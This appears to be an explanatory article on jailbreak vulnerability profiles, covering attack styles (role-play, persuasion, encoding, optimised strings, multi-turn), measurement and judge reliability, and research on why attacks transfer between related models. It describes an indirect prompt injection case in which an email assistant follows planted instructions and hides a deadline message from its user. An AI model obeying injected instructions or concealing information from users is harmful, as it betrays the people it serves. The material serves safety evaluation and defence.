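# Vulnerability fingerprints across model families, versions and fine-tunes

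## Jailbreaks, related models and the three questions

Companies that build large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A *jailbreak* is an input written to make a model answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Models differ in which jailbreaks work on them. One model may answer a harmful request framed as fiction but refuse the same request in cipher, while another does the opposite. A *vulnerability profile* lists how often a model fails on each prompt or against each attack, whereas an ordinary safety score gives one overall rate. A profile distinctive enough to identify a model, or the model it descends from, is a *fingerprint*.

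Profiles matter more because models are customised and replaced. Organisations build a wide range of applications by customising a small number of large models that others developed. A weakness in one such model can therefore reach many products, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) points out in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. Developers also replace their models often, sometimes within months. Anyone who has tested one model for weak points will want to know how far the findings apply to its customised versions and successors.

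### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Testers usually make many attempts and report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that a judge rules successful. The *judge* is a person or, more often, another model that reads each response and decides whether it is a refusal or harmful help. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, point out that the measured success rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. Some judges only look for stock phrases of refusal, while others ask whether the answer would actually help someone who meant harm. A rambling, useless answer would count as a successful attack only with the first kind of judge.

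An *indirect prompt injection* targets AI agents, which are models with access to tools such as a browser, an email account or a code editor. The attacker plants instructions in a document, web page or tool output, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. NIST traces the weakness to applications sending instructions and data to the language model through the same channel, which lets an attacker who controls some of the data insert instructions.

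*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a typical case. A user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages. A marketing email in the inbox contains planted instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant does so, the summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim rather than the attacker.

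Jailbreaks and injections overlap, and researchers draw the line between them in different places. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaking in AI agents, counts an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy, not when it merely diverts an agent from its authorised task. The deadline case would probably not qualify, since marking an email as read is an ordinary action. It makes sense to keep a model's record against jailbreaks separate from its record against injections, because refusing to explain how to build a weapon and ignoring a stray instruction in an inbox are different skills.

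### Attack styles

Mia and colleagues found 116 distinct jailbreak attacks in the research literature. Most are variations on a few general *attack styles*:

- Role-play attacks ask the model to take on a persona, or act out a scene, whose rules conflict with its safety training.
- Persuasion attacks work on the model as one might work on a reluctant person; the kinds in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) include appeals to logic, authority, emotion and urgency, as well as outright coercion.
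- Encoding attacks disguise the request, for instance with a cipher, altered spelling or a translation into a less common language.
- Optimised text strings are sequences of characters, often meaningless to a human reader, that a program finds by automated search and adds to a request.
- Multi-turn attacks apply pressure over a whole conversation, starting from messages that look harmless and moving towards the real request.
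- Adaptive search hands the work to a program, often a second language model, which rewrites the attack in the light of each answer and tries again.

NIST gives two explanations, both from earlier research, for why handwritten attacks work. The first is conflicting goals. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and role-play sets the first kind of training against the second. The second explanation is a gap in safety training. A model may have learned a cipher or a rare language from its general training data, while its safety training contained few harmful requests in that form. It can then understand such a request without recognising that it should refuse. Two models with different training could easily differ in both respects, which is one reason to expect them to have different weak points.

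An attack can combine more than one style. For example, an adaptive search may well settle on a role-play prompt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) sorts attacks along four axes that it describes as overlapping: optimised strings, manipulation of meaning, multi-turn interaction and misuse of an agent's tools.

An attack of any style can be static or adaptive. A *static attack* is fixed in advance, so a tester can give every model the same prompts. Many static attacks use an *attack template*, a fixed wrapper into which the tester inserts different harmful requests. An *adaptive attack* changes in response to the target's answers. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but different models no longer receive the same prompts, so their profiles are harder to compare.

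### How models are related

Most terms for how models are related come from the order in which developers build them. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest step. In it, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. One complete training of this kind is a *pretraining run*, and it produces a *base model*, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant or to refuse requests. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. Angell and colleagues describe it as further training on example conversations, followed by training towards the answers that people prefer. Safety training is part of this stage. Anyone with access to the finished model can train it further for a particular task, such as answering medical questions, to produce a *fine-tune*.

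Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, distinguish the *data recipe* from the *pretraining seed*. The data recipe is the pretraining corpus that results from a particular choice of sources, filtering, deduplication and mixing. The seed is a number that sets the model's random starting state and the order of the training data. Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds produce different base models, even though both are trained on the same texts.

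These relations form a family tree. In the definition that *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives, the root is a pretrained model, and each further round of training adds a child below its parent. Every model except the root has exactly one parent, and models with the same parent are siblings. An invented family by the name of Larch might look like this:

- Larch Base 1, the product of one pretraining run
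  - Larch Chat 1.0, which the developer post-trained from Larch Base 1
    - a hospital's fine-tune of Larch Chat 1.0
    - a bank's fine-tune of Larch Chat 1.0
  - Larch Chat 1.1, which the developer post-trained from Larch Base 1 with more safety examples
- Larch Base 2, the product of a new pretraining run
  - Larch Chat 2.0, which the developer post-trained from Larch Base 2

The hospital's model and the bank's model are siblings. So are Larch Chat 1.0 and 1.1, although customers would see them as an older and a newer version of one product. Larch Chat 2.0 shares no ancestor with either. A *model family* usually means the models that one developer releases under one name and builds by related methods, and the Larch family contains two separate trees. Version numbers are also an unreliable guide to descent, since the developer kept the same base model for 1.1 but replaced it for 2.0. With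 commercial models, outsiders often cannot tell whether a new version keeps the old base model.

Some models are related in ways the family tree doesn't show. A developer can train a model on text written by another company's model, a practice called distillation. The student model then picks up some of the teacher's behaviors without descending from it.

The family trees of openly published models are large and partly on record. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, and traced fine-tunes back to their parents. Members of a family tended to resemble one another in the traits recorded on the site. No public listing can settle whether they also have similar weak points.

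### What a profile shows

Chang and colleagues define a model's vulnerability on a single prompt as the share of its responses that are not refusals. The model's vulnerability profile is the list of these shares for all the prompts. A coarser profile groups the prompts by attack style, as in the table below, which shows attack success rates in per cent for three invented models.

| Attack style | Model A | Model B | Model C |
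|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Persuasion | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Encoding | 10 | 60 | 5 |
| Optimised text strings | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 15 |

A and B have the same average attack success rate but different weak points. A role-play attack succeeds six times in ten against A and once in ten against B, while a filter that catches encoded requests would help B a great deal and A very little. Every one of model C's rates is half of A's, so C looks twice as safe but has the same weak points.

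The Pearson correlation is the usual measure of such likeness. It runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether two lists rise and fall together. It is exactly 1 for A and C, and about −0.89 for A and B. Two models can therefore match in how often they fail but differ in where they fail, or the reverse.

Coarse profiles can also hide differences between models. Two models that both fail on 30 per cent of role-play prompts may fail on entirely different prompts, and only a prompt-by-prompt profile would show the difference.

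### How transfer became a research subject

People wrote most of the early jailbreaks by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program searched for text strings that would make a model answer many kinds of harmful requests. The search needed access to the model's internals, so they ran it on Vicuna and Guanaco, small models that anyone could download.

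According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had been attacking an open chatbot from Meta when one member, Zifan Wang, tried the attack on ChatGPT and it worked. "We didn't set out to attack proprietary large language models and chatbots," his co-author Matt Fredrikson said. Keeping a model's internals secret did not by itself protect it, because an attacker could develop the attack on a smaller open model instead.

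Researchers call it *transfer* when an attack found on a *source model* succeeds against a different *target model*. Transfer was very uneven in the 2023 tests. Zou and colleagues reported success rates of up to 84 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 per cent against Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1 per cent against Anthropic's Claude. They suggested that part of the gap might exist because Vicuna's training data included text from ChatGPT. That is a guess based on a handful of models that have long since been replaced, but it is an early version of the idea that related models might share weak points.

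*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) recounts that the earlier paper left many people believing such strings carry over easily from one model to another. Meade, Patel and Reddy's own later tests found the transfer inconsistent.

### The three questions

Three questions follow. Is a profile stable when someone measures it again? Do related models share it? And does it survive updates?

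Stability has to be settled before the other questions. Model outputs are partly random, so two measurements of one unchanged model will differ somewhat, and a difference between two models means little unless it exceeds that noise. With commercial products, a tester who returns a month later may also be measuring a different system under the same name. Meade and colleagues warn that a company may have patched its model against a known attack without telling anyone, and that outsiders cannot see which filters surround it.

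Whether related models share a vulnerability profile depends on how they are related. The hospital's and the bank's fine-tunes are built on the same assistant, Larch Chat 1.0 and 1.1 share only a base model, and 1.1 and 2.0 may share no more than a developer's habits. Chang and colleagues ask whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They observe that safety research has tended to assume it would, by testing one model and attributing the result to its data and safety training. If that assumption is correct, a developer can trace weak points to particular choices and change those choices. Otherwise, some weak points are accidents of a single run, and the next run will have different ones.

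Updates range from a new pretraining run to a *safety patch*, a change to the model or its surrounding filters meant to stop a known failure. An update can also cause a *regression*, a failure that appears or returns after the change. Developers don't want weak points to survive a patch, but testers save a lot of work when a model's profile changes little between versions.

Testers need to decide whether an old assessment still holds. NIST cautions that an evaluation measures a model's vulnerabilities at one moment, and that the result may change when new attacks appear, the developer trains the model further or its capabilities improve. Repeating every test after every release is expensive, but a tester who knew which parts of a model's vulnerability profile tend to persist could focus on retesting the others.

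Developers need to know which model to fix. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) argue that a harmful prompt needs no fix in a model that already refuses it, so they collected confirmed failures separately for each model. If the hospital finds a weak point in its medical assistant, it can patch its own copy. But if the assistant inherited the fault from Larch Chat 1.0, the bank's model probably has it too, and it would be better to fix the parent model.

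## How a vulnerability profile is measured

A vulnerability profile records the share of a model's responses to each prompt that a judge labeled unsafe. Profiles of several models form a grid, with one row per model and one column per prompt. To fill the grid, a tester chooses harmful requests and attacks, collects several responses from every model to every prompt, and passes each response to a judge. These choices and chance can all change the profile.

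### Choosing the requests and attacks

Testers usually apply every attack on a list to every plain harmful request on another. This makes the comparison between attacks fair, because they are all tested on the same requests, but it produces many responses to judge. Angell and colleagues applied 33 attacks to 313 requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. With 20 models and ten responses to each prompt from each model, they had about two million responses.

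Chang and colleagues used a sparser grid. Part of their prompt set is 1,212 handwritten jailbreaks from a public test set, which cover only a small part of the 27,300 possible pairings of 91 templates with 300 requests. They first removed prompts that overlapped with their models' training examples, since a model may refuse a prompt it was trained on without being any better at resisting that kind of attack. If any prompt overlapped, they dropped its whole template, removing 18 of 114.

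The choice of test requests can also bias the results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the industry consortium MLCommons chose 264 requests for its latest test. The consortium tested about 12,000 candidates on twelve models and kept those that at least two models answered unsafely, preferring the ones that most models handled safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. This is a sensible way to find requests on which models differ, but the resulting rates do not measure how often a model fails on harmful requests in general.

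MLCommons also tried several settings of each attack on three models and kept the settings that worked best. One of the three, a small Qwen model, was later among the models tested. Maple and colleagues warn that this overlap may have inflated its measured vulnerability.

### Sampling several responses

A language model chooses each next piece of text partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is, and a *sampling seed* fixes the random draws. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next piece, so in principle it gives the same answer every time.

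In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much refusals depend on temperature and random seed. Four open models of modest size each answered 876 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label varied across the 20 answers for 18 to 28 per cent of requests. Many of these changes were only between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests with varying labels fell from 24.9 to 11.4 per cent.

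The instability was concentrated in borderline requests. Fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed for 89 per cent of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

Scores for the same jailbreak prompt can vary just as widely. Angell and colleagues scored ten responses to each prompt from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). Most prompts got the same score every time, but nearly one in five got scores spanning the whole range. A tester who sampled only one response to one of those prompts could record either a 0 or a 1.

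A success may therefore be hard to repeat. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took prompts that had already worked once and sent each another 100 times at temperature 1. On average, Claude Sonnet gave a harmful response 46 per cent of the time and Gemini Pro 15 per cent.

Testing at temperature 0 does not reliably remove the variation between runs. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text in all five runs for 73 per cent of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18 per cent. Tiny rounding differences in the processors probably cause the remaining variation. More seriously, temperature 0 hides how often a prompt works, which a profile should record. A prompt that works three times in ten at ordinary settings will tend to look as if it always works or never does. This rate matters because an attacker can try again. Among requests that got full compliance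 at least once in Larsen's test, the median number of tries needed was two.

How many responses are enough depends on how precise the cell has to be. If a model's true failure rate on a prompt is *p* and the tester takes *n* independent responses, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a rate of 50 per cent and 20 responses, the standard error is √(0.25/20), or about 0.11. Nearly three quarters of repeated measurements would land between 40 and 60 per cent. With ten responses the error rises to 0.16, and a tester would need 80 responses to halve the original 0.11. The error is smaller for rates near 0 or 100 per cent. At a rate of 5 per cent, for example, 20 responses give an error of about 0.05.

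The tester must also decide how to summarise the responses. Chang and colleagues sampled 20 responses at temperature 1, discarded garbled text, which small models sometimes produce, and used the share of the rest that were not refusals. Angell and colleagues sampled ten at temperature 0.6 and computed the mean and maximum scores. The mean shows how thoroughly an attack disables a model's safeguards, and the maximum shows what a patient attacker could get. The maximum can rise but not fall as the tester collects more responses, so profiles based on maxima are comparable only if the testers collected the same number.

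### Judging the responses

Chang and colleagues used WildGuard, an open moderation model, to label refusals. By those labels, their models failed to refuse 52.8 per cent of the time on average. After an audit, they put the true figure at 27.8 per cent, because WildGuard had missed many refusals in responses to jailbreaks. If a judge misses refusals equally often everywhere, the overall rate is wrong but the pattern of weak points stays the same. If it misses more of them under certain templates, those templates will seem more effective than they are.

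People find the task hard too. Two of the authors labelled 1,200 responses independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Harmfulness scores are meant to measure more than whether a model refused. The MLCommons standard gives each response two marks from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for supplying information that would help someone carry it out. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either mark makes the response unsafe, so a response fails if it condemns an act but explains how to do it, or if it endorses the act without any practical detail. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao et al., 2025) uses three scores, for how harmful the response is, how closely it matches the request and how detailed it is. If a model goes along with role-play prompts but writes nothing useful, role-play will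 appear as a weakness in a profile based on refusals but may barely appear in one based on practical help.

Judge models given the same instructions still label responses differently. Larsen had two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label about 35,000 responses. They agreed on 89 per cent, but Claude found 2,915 cases of full compliance and Llama only 1,955. Claude's labels were also inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 had produced exactly the same text five times for each of 154 requests, and for nine of those requests Claude did not give all five copies the same label.

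Having a panel of judges vote will even out slips of this kind, but it won't remove errors that the judges share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found that model judges become unreliable when the attack, the model under test or the data changes. This is a particular problem for profiles, because each column of the grid is a different attack and each row is a different model. If a judge misreads one model's style, or the answers that one attack produces, the errors form a pattern in the grid that looks just like a weak point.

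MLCommons instead divides the work among several specialised judges, which check for a refusal, decode disguised text, and then score the two kinds of harm. Measured against human labels, this ensemble passed 16.4 per cent of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9 per cent of safe ones as unsafe. These error rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9 per cent of all safe responses would give every model an unsafe rate of at least 37.9 per cent, and the benchmark's average under attack is less than half of that. The false alarms must be concentrated in certain kinds of response. The human labels are also limited, since nine people labelled an initial 40 responses but only one person labelled the other 819.

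### Separating the template, the request and the pairing

Some requests are hard to get past any model. Hughes and colleagues attacked a range of models with randomly altered copies of each request and counted how many attempts each request took to succeed. They ranked the requests by difficulty for each model and compared the rankings. The Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order, was typically between 0.6 and 0.8, but between 0.3 and 0.5 for one model with an added defence called circuit breaking. The number of attempts varied much more from model to model than the ranking did.

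So two profiles will correlate to some extent even if the models have nothing to do with each other. To find what is particular to a model, a tester has to take out the part that comes from generally strong templates and generally easy requests. Chang and colleagues do this with a least-squares fit, separately for each model:

failure rate = average + template strength + request effect + remainder.

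Suppose an invented model has the following failure rates for two templates and three requests.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template P | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Template Q | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The overall average is 0.45. Template P is 0.15 above it and request 2 is 0.10 below it, so the fit predicts 0.45 + 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.50 for the pair. The measured rate is 0.60. The extra 0.10 is specific to this pair, meaning that template P works better with request 2 than the template's general strength and the request's general difficulty would suggest. With request 3, the same template does 0.10 worse than predicted.

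In a full grid like this one, the template and request values can be calculated directly from averages. Most cells in the real grid are empty, so the fit instead finds the values that together come closest to the measured rates. This works because the same templates and requests recur in many prompts. The remainder still contains sampling noise, so a single odd cell is weak evidence, but a pattern of remainders that two models share would be hard to explain by generally strong attacks.

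A *one-parameter item response model*, or Rasch model, splits up the grid differently. It comes from exam research, where it gives each student one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty. Applied to jailbreaks, it gives each model a susceptibility θ and each prompt a resistance *b*. If *p* is the probability that the model fails on the prompt, then

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = θ − *b*.

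The Rasch model is fitted to all the models together and gives each prompt a single resistance that applies to every model. If one model fails more often than another on one prompt, it must fail more often on every prompt, so the Rasch model cannot fit two models with opposite weak points. Chang and colleagues' fit doesn't have this restriction because it estimates template strengths separately for each model.

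The Rasch model is a useful baseline because, if it described the grid well, one overall number per model would be enough to replace a profile. Its log-odds scale also keeps every predicted failure rate between 0 and 100 per cent, whereas adding effects directly to the rates can produce an impossible 110 per cent. One extra unit of susceptibility raises a failure rate from 50 to 73 per cent, but from 95 only to 98 per cent.

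### Correcting a comparison for noise

Noise makes two models' profiles look less alike than the models are. Chang and colleagues correct for this with two formulas that psychologists have used for over a century. They first measure each profile's consistency by splitting the model's 20 responses to every prompt into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves, computing a profile from each half, and correlating the two.

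If the correlation between the two halves is 0.90, the full profile must be more reliable than that, because each half uses only ten responses. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the full profile's reliability as 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the halves. Here that gives 1.80/1.90, or 0.947. Chang and colleagues found reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.953 in a first batch of twelve models.

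Spearman's correction then divides the observed correlation between two models by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two profiles correlate at 0.75 and have reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.93, the corrected value is

0.75/√(0.95 × 0.93) ≈ 0.80.

Chang and colleagues also ran a good check on the method. They post-trained twelve of their models a second time from the same base models, with the same data in the same order, and changed only how they spread the work over the processors. The correlation between a model and its repeat averaged 0.945 before correction and 0.9999 after, so practically all of the apparent difference was sampling noise. The corrected value was slightly above 1 in a few of the twelve pairs, which can happen because the reliabilities are also estimates.

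The correction accounts only for random variation between responses. If a judge makes the same mistake about both halves of a sample, the profile looks more reliable. The correction also doesn't account for the choice of prompts. Chang and colleagues handle that separately by randomly resampling their list of prompts many times and checking how much the result changes.

Luck also distorts any list of the prompts that work best against a model. If 1,000 prompts each worked half the time and were tested on 20 responses apiece, about 21 would show a success rate of 75 per cent or more by chance. A tester who picked these top scorers would overrate them all. To avoid this, Chang and colleagues use half of the responses to choose the most effective prompts and the other half to score them.

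### Two benchmarks that break down the average

MLCommons tested eight open models with its 264 requests, first in plain wording and then under attack. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. It rose by about 21 points for the three smaller models, so the average for the five larger ones must have stayed roughly the same. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave unsafe responses less often under attack.

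Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. A model may fail to understand a disguised request, the judges may fail to understand a disguised answer, or the model may have learned to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever request it contains. They cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. The selection of requests may also have contributed, since MLCommons kept only requests that some models had answered unsafely in plain wording. This raises the rate of unsafe answers before any attack and leaves less room for attacks to increase it.

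Role-play and template attacks led to unsafe responses 35.7 per cent of the time on average, while encoding attacks and several others averaged between 12 and 15 per cent. A low rate for encoding may only mean that a model cannot read the encoded text, and such a model could become more vulnerable as it becomes more capable. Unsafe rates changed the most for the harms that models refused most reliably in plain wording. For violent crime, the rate rose from 1.56 per cent in plain wording to 16.67 per cent under attack.

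These are averages over eight models, so they are much more reliable than any one model's profile would be. The published baseline rates are consistent with each model having answered each request once. With 24 requests for each kind of harm, a different outcome on one response would shift a model's baseline rate for that harm by about four percentage points.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed *MMJailBench* to separate the effects of different features of a prompt. They tested 16 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Each prompt combines one of 272 harmful requests with one of six framings, such as a story or an academic analysis, and one of five kinds of accompanying image. The instruction appears either as ordinary text or as text inside an image. The combinations make 16,320 prompts, and each model answered every prompt once.

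Overall success rates ranged from 2.17 per cent for GPT-5 to 78.38 per cent for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 was also the judge, so its low figure depends on its own verdicts. For each model and feature, Wang and colleagues then calculated the gap between the highest and lowest success rates among the feature's options. The table gives this gap in percentage points for five of the models.

| Model | Request | Framing | Image | Text or image instruction |
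|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 78.3 | 90.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 | 61.7 | 35.3 | 4.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 65.0 | 15.6 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75.0 | 44.3 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 | 13.3 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

The models are sensitive to different things. Framing has a very large effect on Qwen2.5-VL and the form of the instruction has almost none, whereas form matters more than framing for LLaVA-OneVision. Wang and colleagues also checked whether models had misread the instructions inside images, which helps with the ambiguity that MLCommons ran into. Excluding the misread cases raised the average success rate of image instructions only from 40.59 to 42.34 per cent, still well below the 50.89 per cent for ordinary text, so misreading explains little of the difference.

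Wang and colleagues call framing the dominant source of variation, but their figures show a larger gap between requests than between framings for 14 of the 16 models. These gaps are not a reliable guide to which matters more, because the gap between the highest and lowest values grows with the number of values compared and the noise in each. A model's rate for one request is calculated from 60 responses, and its rate for one framing from 2,720. If all 272 requests were equally difficult and every response were a coin flip, chance alone would spread the measured rates for requests over about 35 percentage points, compared with two or three for the six framings. Comparing models within one column of the table is therefore much safer than comparing the columns.

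## Why attacks transfer between separately built models

Two models built by different companies, with no common ancestor, can still fail on many of the same prompts. This is partly because some attacks are strong against almost every model, and some requests are easy to get almost any model to answer. Angell and colleagues argue that similarity between the models also matters. In their account, an attack is likely to transfer if it is strong on the source model and if the source and target represent ordinary text in similar ways. They first made this case in 2025. The later version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), states it more firmly and presents transfer as a consequence of similarity between models rather than a by-product of safety training.

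### Measuring how alike two models are

As a prompt passes through a language model's layers, the model converts it into a series of long lists of numbers, called internal representations. These are hard to compare directly between two models, because the lists may differ in length and the tenth number in one model has nothing to do with the tenth in the other. But researchers can check whether prompts that have similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other.

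Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its representation of each, four fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt they then found the 100 others with the closest representations, and drew a link from the prompt to each of these neighbours. If *G* is the set of links for one model and *G*′ the set for the other, their *mutual nearest-neighbour similarity* is

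|*G* ∩ *G*′| / |*G* ∪ *G*′|,

the number of links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one of them has. Here is an invented case with four prompts and one neighbour each.

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model X | Nearest neighbour in model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Tax question | Loan question | Loan question |
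| Loan question | Tax question | Cake recipe |

Of the five distinct links found in the two models, three appear in both, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. If each prompt has 100 neighbours out of 10,000, chance alone would give a similarity of about 0.005. Real pairs rarely scored above 0.5, the level at which two models share, on average, two thirds of each prompt's neighbours.

The instructions were deliberately harmless. With harmful ones, two models might have looked alike merely because both were about to refuse. Rotating or rescaling all of one model's representations doesn't affect the measure, since each prompt keeps the same neighbours.

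### From source strength to target success

Angell and colleagues measured transfer on their grid of 33 attacks and 313 requests. A prompt's strength on the source model is its mean score over ten responses, and it succeeds on the target model if the best of its ten scores there is at least 0.5. The transfer score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A score of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success on the target no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that every prompt that succeeded was stronger on the source than every prompt that failed.

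Suppose five prompts have strengths of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 on the source, and only the first and third succeed on the target. Pairing each success with each failure gives six pairs. The success is the stronger prompt in all of them except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

This score measures the order of the prompts, not how many work. A target that fails on only ten of 10,000 prompts could still have an AUROC of 1, if those ten were the strongest on the source. Attacks that work on every model or on none also raise the score for every pair of models, related or not. The useful test is therefore whether the score rises with the similarity between models.

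The 20 models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. No pair with high similarity had weak transfer. Transfer varied among pairs with low similarity and was sometimes strong. So high similarity seems to be enough for transfer, at least among these models, but transfer can happen without it. In a talk on the work, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose.

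The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. Their inference rests on only six models, which form 15 pairs. Four of those pairs are within a family, and three of those four are between Llama models of the same size.

Models from the same family tended to be more alike, and Angell suggested that they may have trained on the same data or on one another's output. They probably had similar safety training too. A correlation across such pairs therefore cannot show which of these similarities makes an attack transfer.

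### Distillation as a test of cause

Angell and colleagues tested whether changing the similarity between two models also changes how well attacks transfer between them. They took three pairs of models from different families and trained the smaller model in each pair (the student) on the larger one's (the teacher's) answers to harmless instructions. The training data included none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests. It did include some of the student's own refusals, because training only on harmless answers would have undone much of the student's safety training.

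During distillation, similarity rose quickly and then levelled off. In the largest pair (Gemma 2 27B as teacher, Qwen 2.5 14B as student), it went from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the two models agreed on about 44 of every 100 neighbours before distillation and 59 after. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation within a family had almost no effect, perhaps because those models were already about as alike as their sizes allowed.

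Transfer from student to teacher rose in all three pairs. Angell described the gain for the 33 existing attacks as "a little bit marginal", though it was larger for the largest pair. For new text strings optimised against each student, the gain was again small in the smallest pair, nearly 50 per cent in relative terms in the middle pair, and higher still in the largest.

In this experiment, the transfer rate for the existing attacks is the teacher's average score on those that are strong against the student. Neither the teacher nor the prompts changed, so no prompt can have become more effective against the teacher. The student did change, which changed the list of attacks that count as strong. If an attack that never worked on the teacher stops working on the student, it leaves the list and the average goes up.

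In an example from Angell, one persona template was highly effective against Qwen 2.5 7B, with an average strength of almost 0.9, but not against Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it also began to refuse requests in that template. Part of Qwen's vulnerability profile had moved towards Llama's, although none of the refusals in the training data came from Llama. However, this is only one template, chosen because the gap between the models was so wide, and the refusals from elsewhere may have contributed to the change.

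The newly optimised strings are better evidence, since different strings can do better against the same teacher. But besides changing the student's representations, distillation gives it the teacher's phrasing and habits, which could also matter. When an audience member asked whether further training of any kind might have made Qwen safer, Angell replied that the evidence could not settle it. Training the same student on a third model's answers, then testing transfer to the original teacher, would help separate the effects of similarity to the teacher and extra training.

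### Personas, ciphers and optimised strings

Angell and colleagues found that persona attacks transfer between models far more often than ciphers do, and better than optimised strings. They suggest that natural-language attacks exploit what models have in common, while ciphers depend on quirks of one model.

Personas were also the most successful attacks overall, which accounts for some of the difference. Suppose a persona works on 60 per cent of requests against every model, and a cipher works on 10 per cent. Even if each model's weak points were independent of the others', 60 per cent of the persona's successes on one model would also work on the next, compared with 10 per cent of the cipher's. Only transfer above these rates would be evidence of shared weak points. Ciphers also require the target to be able to read them. Angell showed a case where a model misunderstood a request with its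 vowels removed and offered to help with a harmless task instead.

The poor transfer of optimised strings is better documented. Meade and colleagues used Zou and colleagues' automated search to find strings on Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them on 13 open models. They counted only the rise in harmful answers above each model's rate without the string. The strings carried over to some models, such as MPT and Koala. But the average rise was close to zero for the six models whose developers had used *preference training* (training towards the answers people prefer) for safety.

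The 2023 measurements could still be right, since most of the disagreement comes from the choice of target models. When Meade and colleagues copied the original set-up, including its cruder judge, they got similar figures for the open models that Zou and colleagues had tested. They also tested Llama 2 7B, for which the earlier paper hadn't reported transfer results, and found no transfer.

Strings also failed to transfer between the 7B and 13B chat models of Llama 2, although one would expect such closely related models to be very similar. This failure is compatible with the similarity account of Angell and colleagues, which predicts transfer only for strong attacks. Strings optimised directly against the 13B model were weak, raising its rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average. Strings from the 7B model had to work on the 13B model, which resisted nearly every attack.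 Such a pair can have a low transfer rate and still have a respectable AUROC, because the few prompts that do work may be the ones that source strength would predict.

Meade and colleagues then looked at models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers. Several of these were almost as safe as the preference-trained models when harmful requests were plainly worded, but much weaker under attack. After 100 steps of the search, strings raised the rate of harmful responses by 40 points or more on the imitation-trained models, but did not raise it on Llama 2 7B Chat or one of the Starling models. Strings found on other models also transferred more often to the imitation-trained models.

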